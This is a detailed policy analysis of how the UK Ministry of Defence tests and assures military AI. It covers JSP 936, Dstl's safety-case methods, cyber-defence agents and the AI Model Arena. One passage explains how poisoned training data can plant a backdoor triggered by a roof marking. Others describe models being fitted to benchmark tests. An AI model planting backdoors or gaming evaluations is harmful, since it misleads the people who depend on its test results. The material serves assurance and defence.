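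At least some of Part 2 exists. The King's College London training page *The UK's AI Principles* refers teams to a tool in one of Part 2's appendices for identifying the people a system might affect. But *Supporting Resources*, from the same site, tells readers to ask their contact at the Ministry or Dstl if they want to see Part 2, and there is no sign that the Ministry has published it since. The handbook gives industry some practical guidance, but a start-up with no such contact still cannot see the toolkit that officials will use to assess its product's ethical risks.

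### What counts as enough?

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence: Challenges in Operationalising JSP 936* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow looked for practical difficulties in applying the directive. They used a "structured interpretive review", a systematic reading of the requirements in Part 1. They found eight areas of difficulty, the first being the adequacy of evidence and argument, according to the abstract in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. This kind of review can show that a requirement is unclear or hard to meet, but finding out how often project teams fail to meet it would take a study of the projects themselves.

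People who use the directive have had the same difficulty with evidence. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that the directive was useful for "anchoring and orientating" discussions but that they needed more detail. Companies that test AI systems struggle to work out which criteria to apply, because the minimum requirements for "safe" and "responsible" differ between uses. The Ministry acknowledged in the RAISO report that turning its policy into guidance for particular uses was an "ongoing task".

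CSIS proposes that the Defence AI Centre publish the minimum assurance it expects at each of the directive's five risk ratings. Suppliers could then plan and price their testing before they bid, and risk owners could compare the results with the published minimum.

There are reasons to be wary of requiring a minimum amount of technical testing. The Army wrote in its statement that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic", and suppliers may do only the minimum. The ethics panel's 2024 discussion also included the argument that teams must weigh ethical considerations against each other, which no checklist can do for them. That is a good argument against scoring ethics with a form, but a much weaker one against a minimum for technical testing.

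### Could outside testers do the work?

The Ministry could get around its staff shortage by paying companies to test AI systems. It already relies on contractors for other testing. The defence company QinetiQ runs trials and evaluation at 16 Ministry sites under a long-term agreement. Several people told Karner and colleagues that outside help with AI assurance was "critical" because defence lacked the skills and resources to do it all itself. Outside testing would also provide some independence, because RAISOs do not test systems and suppliers have an interest in their own products passing.

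The market for this work is still weak. The study found that assurance companies often cannot see a system's training data or find out how the armed forces will use it. Many concentrate on the most advanced models, although defence also needs help with a wider range of AI. Small companies may be unable to take on the risk of a defence project, particularly if they cannot keep the rights to a tool they develop. Short contracts discourage them from investing, since a project may end after the pilot stage.

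Related problems reduce demand. Some buyers regard assurance as a box-ticking exercise, or assume that anything the government has bought has already been assured. Others want to buy assurance but do not know what to ask for, because the word can mean anything from a narrow technical test to a full review of legal compliance. Secrecy limits the choice to companies with security clearance. Funding is also slow to arrive. For example, according to the study, much of the Ministry's funding for autonomy will not come until 2027.

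The lack of certification for assurance companies hurts both buyers and good companies. A good company has no accepted way to prove that it is better than a bad one, so buyers who cannot judge the work have little reason to pay more for it. These buyers often adapt their own procedures instead of hiring the good company.

One official wanted the government to set the criteria and thresholds, and contractors and other outside providers to produce the evidence. The government would validate the system with its own testers or another company's. This seems a sensible division of work, but it depends on thresholds that the Ministry has yet to publish. CSIS suggests starting from the civilian certification scheme for assurance providers that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was planning, and adding defence requirements. Cyber Essentials, a civilian cybersecurity certificate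 that many defence suppliers must hold, is a precedent. The government announced the department's break-up in July 2026, so the Ministry will have to work with whichever body inherits the scheme.

External testing also has limits. One interviewee would not trust a process wholly outside "Crown control". Karner and colleagues also point out that an organisation that pays others to do its testing does not develop the skills itself. The Ministry would still need some experts of its own, at least to recognise a poor test report.

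### Buying AI at speed

The Ministry has made buying faster. Since April 2026 it has had a three-month route for software, AI and off-the-shelf products, according to CSIS. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award.

Three months leaves little time for testing. At four flights a day, the trials needed to show a failure rate below 1% would take up most of that period. Testing does not have to finish before the Ministry signs a contract, but if it continues afterwards, the contract has to require it, pay for it and let the Ministry act on the results. Cooke argues that standard defence contracts do not yet do this for AI, and makes six recommendations:

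1. Train procurement staff in AI, with certificates and compulsory refresher courses.
2. Publish a common vocabulary for describing AI systems, including how much authority each one has, so that buyers can compare them.
3. Make the AI Model Arena, the Ministry's scheme for testing suppliers' models, permanent and connect its results to monitoring in service.
4. Write standard contract terms on rights to data and models, on continuity if a supplier fails, and on disclosure of the supplier's own suppliers.
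5. Require assurance throughout a contract, with money set aside for monitoring and retraining.
6. Develop a market of assurance companies that can work for defence.

In the fourth recommendation, Cooke proposes that a neutral third party hold copies of an AI system's training data and its weights, the numerical settings that training produces. The system depends on both, but the Ministry's standard terms on intellectual property cover patents, designs and technical documents. If the company that made the vehicle detector went out of business and the army then bought a new camera, the army might have to start again unless it had the weights and the original pictures. JSP 936 directs teams to consider access to such material, but a right of access is little use once the company has closed.

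Her proposals for updates are more debatable. She wants a quicker approval route for routine changes, such as retraining on new data from the same operational domain, without a full round of testing each time. Faster approval is needed because an enemy can repaint its vehicles faster than a team can repeat months of trials. But retraining can damage the detector's existing abilities, so a quicker route would be safe only if the detector had to pass a fixed set of old tests after every change.

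Cooke also wants RAISOs to make routine decisions about retraining. That conflicts with the Ministry's description of the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". A RAISO responsible for a whole organisation is unlikely to know when a particular detector needs retraining on new pictures. The project's senior owner would be a better choice, with the RAISO checking that somebody has the job.

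Cooke identifies these gaps by comparing the directive with the contracts and procurement rules. She gives no example of a military AI system that failed because its contract lacked the right terms. The gaps look serious, but nobody has shown publicly how much harm they have done.

### What outsiders can check

Later reports and commentary have focused on secrecy and weak oversight. In November, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported the Ministry's answer to a freedom of information request. The Ministry keeps no central record of when staff use AI to write policy documents, and leaves individuals to verify what the software produces. This does not necessarily breach the directive, which excludes low-risk office assistants and makes staff responsible for checking the assistants' output. But without a central record, the Ministry would struggle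 to find out how often those checks fail.

In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the Ministry is implementing its plans. They put planned spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030 and warn that, without these measures, rapid investment could undermine the security it is meant to provide.

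Testing is already mandatory on paper, but the public cannot see which of the compulsory requirements teams have tailored. Publishing more would therefore probably achieve more than adding another rule. The Ministry could not publish everything, because a list of the detector's blind spots would help an enemy hide tanks, but it could publish how many projects had tailored their testing requirements and at what risk ratings.

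### An aiming point without a date

The Ministry defended a gradual approach before most of this criticism appeared. In the November 2024 cover note, it called the directive an "aiming point" and said that it did not expect everything to be in place overnight. It also said that organisations would learn by doing and that demanding too much too soon could hold back essential research.

This was a reasonable position in 2024, when a strict deadline might have stopped useful projects because they lacked a template, or encouraged teams to fill in forms without doing the work. It becomes less convincing as time passes. The Ministry set no date for reaching the aiming point, so no organisation can be late. Meanwhile, the department has shortened its buying process to three months and, in the leadership letter of June 2026, urged all its staff to use AI boldly.

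The directive's one deadline was for its own review, due by November 2026, but the public version still appears to be 1.1, dated November 2024. The Ministry may have carried out a review without publishing the result, or it may be waiting for the "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" it announced in the June letter. That document is meant to lead to detailed action plans for each area of defence, but it does not appear to be public yet either.

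Dates would not be hard to add, since the RAISOs already report every year. If each RAISO also had to count the unmet requirements and say when the organisation expected to meet them, the Ministry could publish the totals without revealing any particular system's weaknesses.

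## What has Dstl's research added to the methods?

Dstl's research has given project teams better ways to organise evidence about an AI system and to look for its weak points. It has also produced a process for testing software that defends military computer networks. But it has not established how much evidence is enough. Contractors did much of the work. Outsiders can learn more about the methods than about how well the systems performed.

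### Seven layers of evidence

To rely on the vehicle detector, the army needs to trust its neural network, the drone's processor, the training pictures and the link to the analyst's screen. In its 2021 guide, Dstl divides an AI system into seven layers, each of which needs its own evidence. Some of that evidence shows how the company worked, such as records of who checked the labels, and the rest comes from testing the product.

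| Layer | Evidence the team needs | Example for the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What users need, and how developers turned that into data and tests | The army's list of vehicles, terrain and weather |
| Computing hardware | Correct set-up, speed and precision | Timed tests on the drone's own processor |
| Data | Relevance, correct labels, known origin, protection from tampering | Several people label the same pictures and compare their answers |
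| Algorithm | Tests on normal, faulty and hostile inputs | A separate team's test results |
| Integration | What the rest of the system does when an input or the network fails | Tests of the iced-lens warning |
| System | Safe behaviour in the real setting, with real users | Flights over snow with analysts at the screen |
| Systems of systems | Behaviour alongside other systems | Two drones that see one tank don't report two |

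An enemy could attack any of these layers. Legal and ethical duties apply to all of them, and Dstl does not treat regulation as a separate layer.

Dstl advises running most or all of the tests on the hardware that the system will use in service, where possible. Companies often train a network on large computers and then run it on a small processor that stores numbers less precisely. Suppose the detector marks anything that scores above 0.50. The company's computer gives a half-hidden tank a score of 0.504, but the drone's processor rounds this to 0.50, so the analyst never sees a mark.

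One threat at the data layer is a backdoor, a hidden flaw that changes the network's behaviour only in very specific circumstances. An enemy can plant one by changing a small amount of training data. For example, the detector might ignore any vehicle with a yellow triangle on its roof. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because the flaw would not show up in tests without yellow triangles. This is one more reason to record where the pictures came from.

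Simulated tests need supporting evidence too, because computer-generated snow may differ from real snow. Dstl thinks reusable test environments with their own assurance cases would be very valuable, since each new project could build on earlier checks.

The layers can help a team notice that it has no evidence about, say, the processor, but they are less useful for combining the evidence it does have. Dstl acknowledged that pieces of evidence fit together less well for AI than for conventional software.

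### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* for Dstl while at Adelard, a London company that specialises in safety arguments. They had two fairly modest, unarmed machines in mind, a surveillance drone and a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass. The templates leave out the wider ethical and legal questions about autonomous fighting systems.

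Each template links claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is the factual material that supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. The templates also use "side claims", which state what must be true for a step in the argument to work. Adapted to the detector, the template for a sensor that uses machine learning might look like this:

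- Claim: over snow in daylight, the detector finds at least 90% of military vehicles.
- Argument: the company developed the detector soundly and it did well in trials, so the army can expect similar results in service.
- Side claim: the trials resembled the conditions of service.
- Evidence: the company's training records, and a trial report in which the detector found 190 of 200 vehicles.

A defeater is a reason to doubt the case. Suppose a reviewer notices that all 200 vehicles stood in the open, although an enemy would put nets over them. This is an undercutting defeater. It damages the side claim, so the trial result no longer supports the main claim, but it doesn't show that the detector misses vehicles under nets. If the team then flies a second trial and the detector finds only 25 of 40 vehicles under nets, that result is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to believe that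 the claim is false.

The team could retrain the detector on pictures of netted vehicles and test it again. It could also narrow the claim to vehicles in the open, which would be honest but might make the detector much less useful. It should not just average the results of the two trials. Bloomfield and colleagues want teams to record defeaters in the assurance case itself, where the person accepting the risk can see them.

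Adelard found many of its defeaters through two workshops in the summer of 2020, with participants from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and outside experts from the United States and Germany. The list for a sensor that uses machine learning includes faulty test equipment, unrealistic simulations, too few difficult cases and training data that enemies have poisoned. A new team can start from that list, but it still has to think about its own system. The templates are meant as scaffolding, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn against treating them as forms to fill in.

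The hardest step is combining evidence from development with evidence from trials. One way is to use the development evidence to set an initial degree of confidence, and then update it with the trial results. Consider a simplified example in which the detector's warning for an iced lens fails either 0.1% of the time or 1% of the time. The team has good development records and is 80% confident in the lower rate. It then runs 100 trials without a failure. A detector with the lower rate has about a 90.5% chance of doing that, and one with the higher rate about 36.6%. By Bayes' rule, the team's confidence in the lower rate becomes:

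(0.8 × 0.905) ÷ (0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.366) ≈ 0.91

A more sceptical team that started at 50% would reach only 71% after the same trials, so two honest teams could disagree about whether the detector is ready. Bloomfield and colleagues point to conservative Bayesian methods, which make cautious assumptions about the starting point, but they call this step "extremely important and technically challenging". They also describe the broader problem of calculating confidence from a list of doubts as a research topic. In many cases, people will have to judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

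### Guards around the network

Another Adelard template covers a sensor with a monitor around it. The monitor's "guards" detect trouble, and its recovery actions put the system into a safer state. Bloomfield and colleagues kept machine learning out of the guards in their example because the guards need stronger assurance than the network does.

There are three types of guard. An environmental guard checks whether conditions are still suitable. For the detector, a simple light sensor could show that it is too dark. A health guard checks whether the network is handling a particular input poorly. A behaviour guard looks for abnormal results, such as 400 marks in an hour when 40 is usual. The recovery action might be to warn the analyst or, for a driverless vehicle, to slow down, stop or return to its starting point.

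Gross changes such as darkness are much easier to detect than subtle ones. For subtle changes, developers can train a network to produce a confidence value, c, along with its prediction, P. During training, they calculate the network's error from an adjusted answer:

cP + (1 − c)T

T is the correct answer. Suppose T is 1 for a picture of a tank, but the network predicts 0.2. If the network's confidence, c, is 1, the adjusted answer is also 0.2, which is badly wrong. If c is 0.25, the adjusted answer is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the error is much smaller. The network therefore does better in training if it reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Developers add a penalty for low confidence to stop the network from reporting it all the time.

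The resulting number is not a probability (0.9 does not mean that the network is right nine times in ten), so testers have to find out which values are safe and check again whenever the model changes.

For the health guard, software can make small changes to the parts of a picture that most influence the network's answer. If 97 of 100 altered copies still produce the answer "tank", the confidence value is 0.97. A high value shows that the answer is stable, but the network could give the same wrong answer to all 100 copies of an unfamiliar object, so a team using this guard would still need an environmental guard.

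Using several sensors also helps, but only if they make different mistakes. If five independent detectors each find 90% of vehicles, a majority vote finds about 99.1%. But if the company trained all five on pictures without nets, they may all miss the same tank, and the vote won't help. A guard has the same weakness if it relies on the detector's own camera. An enemy might also deliberately trigger the guard's warning until the analyst stops using the software.

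### Assurance 2.0 and AMLAS

The templates apply ideas from *Assurance 2.0*, a broader method proposed by Bloomfield and Rushby (2020). They suggested building cases mainly from deductive steps, in which the conclusion must be true if everything supporting it is true. Good trial results for the detector do not by themselves imply good results in service, so the team has to add the claim that the trials resembled service, which a reviewer can then challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby also want people to write counter-cases arguing against the system, because a team that has spent two years on a detector will tend to notice the evidence in its favour.

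Other researchers have started to automate some of the checking. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses a logic engine to analyse cases written with Adelard's software. A program of this kind could find a gap or contradiction in an argument, but it could take account of a practical fact, such as soldiers putting nets over tanks, only if somebody had written it down.

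Researchers have also applied the method to civilian work on advanced AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses it on a case about people misusing a model for cyberattacks. One claim in the case was that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day, and the case already included a doubt about this claim. Under Assurance 2.0, developers must defeat such a doubt, reduce it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The researchers noted that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for sufficient evidence, presumably because the threshold depends on the use.

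The University of York developed a related method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). A team using it builds an assurance case as it works from safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment. Rob Ashmore of Dstl had earlier written a survey of machine-learning assurance with Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson of York, who also helped write AMLAS. The survey is on the reading list in Dstl's 2021 guide.

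### Testing agents that defend networks

Dstl went beyond arguments and templates in its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), which ended in March 2025. The programme developed software agents that respond to cyberattacks without waiting for a person. Most of the agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulated network and gradually favours those that earn the most points. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led their development and funded more than £20 million of research by its suppliers, according to its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025).

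QinetiQ developed the blueprint for testing the agents. Its *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes a six-phase process but does not name the phases. Testers identify the main risks, gather evidence to reduce uncertainty about them, and repeat the cycle as developers improve the agent.

QinetiQ tried the process on agents that Frazer-Nash and two other companies had trained. The agents defended a model of a military communications network with several kinds of user, four mission objectives and two types of simulated attacker. QinetiQ first tested them in the PrimAITE simulator, then moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a more realistic network of virtual computers. QinetiQ was independent of the agents' developers, but its own programme team had supplied both test environments, so ideally somebody else would check them.

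The testers measured whether users could still carry out their missions. They compared the network's performance with no attack and no agent, with an attack, and with an agent helping it recover. They also ran the agent without an attack to see whether it did harm.

That last test can change whether the agent seems worth using. Suppose a headquarters normally sends 100 messages an hour. An attack reduces this to 40, and the agent restores it to 85. With no attack, the agent blocks some harmless traffic and only 92 messages get through. It saves 45 messages in every hour of attack but loses 8 in every quiet hour. By message count alone, the agent is worth running only if the network is under attack more than about 15% of the time (8 ÷ 53). A commander who knows this might still want it, because messages during an attack may matter more.

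QinetiQ published no scores but reported differences between the simulator and the more realistic environment, due partly to how each was configured. It concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust.

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) summarises the developers' results from six ARCD projects. In an early PrimAITE test, a trained agent scored higher than a set of expert-written rules in about half of cases. That is a poor reason to replace the rules, although the agent did adapt to an accidental network fault that the rules had missed. In a simulated ship's control system, agents found winning strategies more than 95% of the time even though they saw only 75% of the alerts.

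Performance on unfamiliar networks is more important for assurance. One type of agent trained on a nine-computer network won 93.5% of the time on a different nine-computer network, almost as often as agents trained there (94.4%). An early result for a 50-computer network was 88.4%. These figures are encouraging, but Miles and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may have thousands of computers and that most of the projects had trained and tested on only a few network layouts or types of attacker.

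### Looking for the attack that works

An agent can also learn to beat only one particular attacker. The programme tested for this by measuring "exploitability", which is how much an attacker gains by switching from its current tactics to the best ones a search can find against that defender. Frazer-Nash (2024) reported that further work on the defender cut exploitability from 39.52 to −12.50 in one simulator, so the search no longer found a better attack. In PrimAITE, it reported a fall of 81%, from 0.01938 to 0.0036. The two scales differ, so only the changes are comparable.

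This is a better way to test against an intelligent enemy than counting failures in random trials, because the tester looks for the worst case. But the result depends on how good the search is. A score below zero means that one attacking program found nothing better in one simulator, and a human team with six months to search might still succeed.

In *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) found that the usual way of scoring these agents can also be misleading. Dstl and the National Cyber Security Centre funded their work at the Alan Turing Institute. Simulators divide time into steps. In a typical step, the attacker acts first, then the defender, and then the simulator counts the compromised computers. If the attacker takes over a computer and the defender immediately restores it, the simulator doesn't count it as compromised, even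 though an attacker on a real network might have used that moment to steal a password.

The three researchers therefore proposed counting compromised computers both during and at the end of each step, and keeping the higher number:

score = max(number during the step, number at the end)

If three computers are compromised during a step and the defender restores one, the usual count is two and the new count is three. The researchers used this new score to compare ways of rewarding agents in training. They trained agents 25 times for each combination of settings, on networks of 2 to 50 computers and on a more complex network of 13, and ran each trained agent through 1,000 episodes. They also looked separately at the worst 5% of results, which matter more than the average if one bad breach could stop a mission.

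Many developers give agents a long list of rewards and penalties, but on the simpler networks agents did best with just two: a point for each step in which no computer was compromised, and a point off when all were. Agents that got only the penalty did worst, probably because they seldom received useful feedback. These findings come from simulations with scripted attackers, so they don't prove that simple rewards are best on a warship. More generally, the flaw in the scoring shows that a project team should find out exactly when a simulator takes its measurements before relying on a high score.

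### Language models and attacks on AI

There is less public detail about methods for language models. Dstl's *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge* describes research with Frazer-Nash on using LLMs to summarise the large volume of data that wargames produce. The research demonstrates a use for the models, but a team would still need evidence that the summaries are dependable.

Adelard's approach would fit this problem. The main claim might be that a summary includes every event that would change a commander's decision. As evidence, experts could list those events before seeing the summary and then count how many the model left out. If the experts read the summary first, a reviewer could raise the undercutting defeater that they may have overlooked the same events as the model.

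Research on attacks against AI is also hard to judge from outside. The Frazer-Nash newsletter mentions work at the Alan Turing Institute on backdoors in cyber-defence agents, and other work on agents based on language models, but gives no results for either. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an industry opinion piece, credits Dstl with deep expertise in attacks on AI but calls British efforts fragmented.

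The government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024, according to the Alan Turing Institute. It had over £8 million of government funding, according to Plexal's *LASR work commences*, and its partners include the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. In one project, LASR asks small companies for ways to secure AI supply chains, including by monitoring AI that runs on equipment in critical infrastructure. The AI Security Institute lists both LASR and Dstl as partners, so results could in principle pass between civilian and military testers. These announcements do not make clear what Dstl itself contributes to LASR.

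### Do the tests predict failures in service?

A useful test would give low marks to systems that later fail and identify the conditions in which they fail. Dstl and its contractors do not appear to have published a comparison of any of these methods' results with later failures. Bloomfield and colleagues judged their templates by criteria such as usability, clarity and coverage of known problems, but a clear, well-organised argument could still be wrong about how a detector behaves in slush. In 2021 they were still validating the templates and planned to apply them next to a particular autonomous vehicle.

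ARCD came closer, because QinetiQ could check whether an agent's results in PrimAITE held up in PalisAIDE. Without the scores, though, outsiders cannot tell how much performance dropped. Some agents were also tested on physical equipment. Miles and colleagues describe a trial in which an agent defended a test network of sensors, computers and a robot against a real attack, and its responses were comparable to a human defender's. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) reports a "world-first demonstration" on a representative military control system. These trials show that the agents can work outside a simulator, but not how often they fail.

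Work outside Dstl suggests that the gap between simulation and reality matters. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested cyber-defence agents with a commercial security product and learned things they could not have learned from simulation.

The Ministry has tried to connect simulated and live tests for other autonomous systems too. Janes (2023) reported that in Project Zeus, a group led by the Radnor Range test site in Wales built a digital copy of the range, generated evidence in it and checked that evidence in live trials. The group demonstrated this for Dstl over three days, which is long enough to show that the process works but too short to learn much about rare failures. At four flights a day, for example, there would be 12 flights. Even if all 12 succeeded, Dstl could conclude with 95% confidence only that the system fails on fewer than about 22% of flights.

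Dstl could test its methods without publishing any system's weaknesses. Before a detector entered service, the team would record every unresolved defeater and the miss rate it expected in each set of conditions. A year later, Dstl would compare that record with what had happened. If 24 of 30 known misses involved nets, and the team had listed nets as a defeater, the method would have correctly identified the main weakness. If most misses had a cause that nobody had listed, the search for defeaters would need to improve.

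## How does the Ministry test AI models that it buys?

The Ministry of Defence compares suppliers' models in a testing scheme called the AI Model Arena, which opened in March 2026. The Ministry does not appear to have published any results from it. A project team that wants to use one of those models must then test it in its intended conditions, under the same directive that covers AI the Ministry builds itself. Suppliers often keep their data and training methods secret, which makes the project team's testing harder.

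### Testing a sealed product

Suppose the company that makes the vehicle detector sells it to the army as a sealed program. The army can feed in pictures and look at the marks the detector returns, but it cannot see the training pictures, the network's weights or the company's own failed tests. With enough pictures of its own, the army can still measure, for example, how often the detector misses vehicles in snow.

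The detector's test score will be too high if the company trained it on some of the army's test pictures. This can happen by accident when both use the same public collection. Without a list of the training pictures, the army cannot check for this or search the pictures for examples that an enemy has planted. It also has to guess where the detector's weak points are. For example, the army may never think to test it with pictures of tanks on railway wagons unless the company's engineers mention that they had none to train it on.

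When software runs on the supplier's own computers, the supplier can also change it without warning. If the army tests the detector in March and the supplier updates it in April, the test results are for an older version than the one in use.

The company may not know everything about the model either, because it may have started with a network that a second firm trained on pictures labelled by a third. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) trace the wider problem to three causes: customers understand the products less well than suppliers do, suppliers have too little incentive to be open, and nobody has settled who should carry out which checks.

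### What the directive asks of suppliers

The section on suppliers in the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024) puts most of the duties on the Ministry's own teams, which have to pass them on through contracts:

- Competence: the team must make suppliers show that they can deliver a product that people can trust for its intended use. If safety is at stake, this means the right people, processes and experience, and evidence to support the safety argument.
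- Borrowed components: most developers use other people's software, including open-source software. The team must make suppliers give "compelling arguments" that this has not undermined confidence in the result.
- Data: somebody must document the origin of all training and test data, including data from third parties, and check that its use was legal and ethical.
- Existing models: before anybody reuses a model, the risk owner must have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and operational design domain (ODD) to understand the risk.
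- Export controls: teams should check whether foreign rules restrict the data, as well as the algorithms and models, because the Ministry needs to be free to modify and operate the system.

The data requirement is the hardest to meet. A company with 50,000 pictures of vehicles can record where each one came from, but the developer of a large language model probably could not do the same for training text taken from much of the internet. Read literally, the requirement would exclude most commercial language models. A team can tailor the requirement and manage the extra risk, but the Ministry gives no guidance in the directive on how much missing information is too much.

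The Ministry accepts that assurance can be harder for bought AI than for traditional software. When a supplier's evidence falls short, the team may have to create "additional assurance capabilities". For the detector, that might mean flying more trials because the company will not share its test records. Buyers should include the cost of this extra work when they compare bids, since it could make a cheap detector more expensive overall than one that comes with test records.

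A model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data. So if the army retrained the detector on secret pictures, the company might need vetted staff and secure computers to support its own product.

### A card that buyer and supplier complete together

Powell and Oswald, of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), proposed a way to get more information from suppliers. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities in 2023, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Their report is about national security bodies in general, but military buyers have much the same problem.

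Their method uses a system card that is longer than the usual short summary. Once complete, it serves as the assurance case. It has six parts, which might look like this for the detector:

| Part of the card | What it records | Example for the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Purpose, responsible staff and main concerns, perhaps rated red, amber or green | Amber: no tests in falling snow |
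| Mission and legal basis | Users, prohibited uses, alternatives to AI, legal powers | For analysts only, not for guiding weapons |
| Supply chain | Who did each stage of the work, and where the data, hardware and models came from | The firm that labelled the pictures |
| Performance and security | Results for different conditions, reasons for choosing each measure, tests against attacks | Separate miss rates for desert and snow |
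| Ethics | Evidence on fairness, transparency, accountability, empowerment and privacy | How often it mistakes tractors for tanks |
| Monitoring and updates | Staff training, error reports, dates for updates and reviews | A new entry after every retraining |

The customer alone completes the part on mission and law, and suppliers can contribute to three of the others. For sensitive projects, Powell and Oswald want the supplier to involve at least one person with security clearance, so that the two sides can talk openly.

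The new model card is meant to fix a weakness of ordinary model cards, which often do not separate claims from evidence. A government interviewee complained that people can "just write down an opinion" on ordinary cards. On the new card, a supplier that calls its detector robust would have to attach evidence, such as a report from people who had tried to fool it.

Powell and Oswald considered asking every supplier for the same set of tests. Common tests would make products easy to compare and let experts check a few measures thoroughly, but they would suit some uses poorly and encourage box-ticking. Powell and Oswald preferred a short list of approved methods, with guidance on choosing between them and completed cards as examples. They left that guidance for others to write.

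If a supplier refuses to share information, the buyer's main tool is the contract. A police lawyer told the researchers that "contract is king". Useful clauses would allow audits and spot checks, if necessary in a secure setting to protect the supplier's trade secrets. Others would require the supplier to report and fix faults, identify customers who might pose a security risk, and keep dated copies of the software. If the software overlooked a tank, investigators could then examine the version in use at the time rather than a later one.

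If the supplier still refuses, the customer has to fill in as much of the card as it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A warranty might compensate the army for a bad detector, but it would not protect a patrol from driving into an ambush. Powell and Oswald ask whether refusing to reveal the source of training data should be a red flag, but they leave the question open. At the least, the team should record the refusal in the assurance case as an unresolved doubt, so that whoever accepts the risk can see it.

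### When the review becomes a formality

No single expert can review such a card. Interviewees wanted technical, legal and ethical reviewers, along with people who know the job the system will do. One suggested a board that would advise a senior official. Powell and Oswald also say that the people who enter evidence on the card should not be the ones who assess it.

They warn that assurance can still turn into "a rubber-stamping exercise". Interviewees doubted that review boards would have time for every system. Approvers may also be reluctant to take responsibility for something that nobody understands as a whole, so they may rely on somebody else's signature. A busy official might read only the summary, see green ratings and approve the detector. If the performance section contains an impressive 95%, people may not notice that every test took place in good weather. Software that fills in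 cards automatically could make this worse, because nobody would have to think about what is missing.

Site visits and independent operational tests would help. Most interviewees did not think that independent oversight bodies were essential to assurance, although one warned that internal assessors might judge their own work too leniently. Counting rejections would be another simple check. If a board had approved all of its last 60 cards without asking for a new test, somebody should review how it works.

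Powell and Oswald illustrated the method with three hypothetical cases and recommended trying it on real systems. The Alan Turing Institute acknowledges in *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a summary for the government's collection of assurance techniques, that the method needs wide expertise and depends on suppliers who may be reluctant to share what they know. The method will probably work best with small companies that badly want the contract, because the largest AI developers have many other customers and less reason to open their records.

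### Comparing up to 100 models

The AI Model Arena instead runs the models and records what they do. The Defence AI Centre built it with Advai, a British company, and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. The Arena can assess up to 100 models at once, according to the Ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published on 10 November 2025.

It grew out of a Royal Navy project with Advai and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that works on public-sector data problems. In that project, the Ministry ran its first independent side-by-side tests of AI models from several suppliers.

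*The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025) describes how Advai and its customer choose a use, such as recognising objects or finding information, and design tests for it. Suppliers submit trained models through a common software interface, and every model goes through the same tests. The customer can then compare the results on a dashboard with live leaderboards.

The Ministry lists four categories of test. For the detector, they might work as follows:

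- Performance: how many of the vehicles does it find?
- Reliability: does it behave consistently in normal conditions, for example by marking the same parked truck in every frame?
- Robustness: does it still work at dusk or in light snow?
- Security: can an enemy fool it with a painted pattern?

The tests measure only how a model behaves, so a supplier can take part without handing over its training data. This makes the Arena a useful way to check sales claims. But the Ministry cannot use it to find out where the data came from, so the Arena cannot replace the supply-chain part of a system card.

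Fawcett claims that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times more models than a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. These are the builder's own figures from before the Arena opened, and he gives no data to support them. He also argues that the Arena is not a benchmark, because it tests models in realistic, changing situations instead of on a narrow, fixed dataset. Realistic tests are better, but suppliers who get feedback and resubmit can still fit their models to the tests, as with any benchmark. Advai could limit this by holding back some pictures for the final score.

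The Arena went live in March 2026, as planned, according to Hogan Lovells. On 3 September the Ministry advertised a new competition for software that recognises military objects from drones operating in a swarm over land. The notice, the UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, sets out three stages. Suppliers were due to submit models between 16 September and 11 October. Those who progressed would work with military users from 14 to 30 October, using more representative data and feedback from live exercises. The final stage, for suppliers selected after that, is due in early 2027.

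The timetable left three days between the end of the first stage and the start of the second, which was probably possible only because software does most of the scoring. The Ministry has promised feedback to suppliers, but outsiders cannot see how many took part, what the models scored or whether any was good enough to use.

In 2026, CSIS described the Arena as a working pilot that had not been made permanent and had no published plan for suppliers to follow. The Arena also has no set process for passing its results to the people who monitor a system in service. If those people had the results and the detector found 85% of vehicles at dusk in the Arena but only 70% in service, the army would know that something had changed and could test the detector again.

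### Why the top score is not an approval

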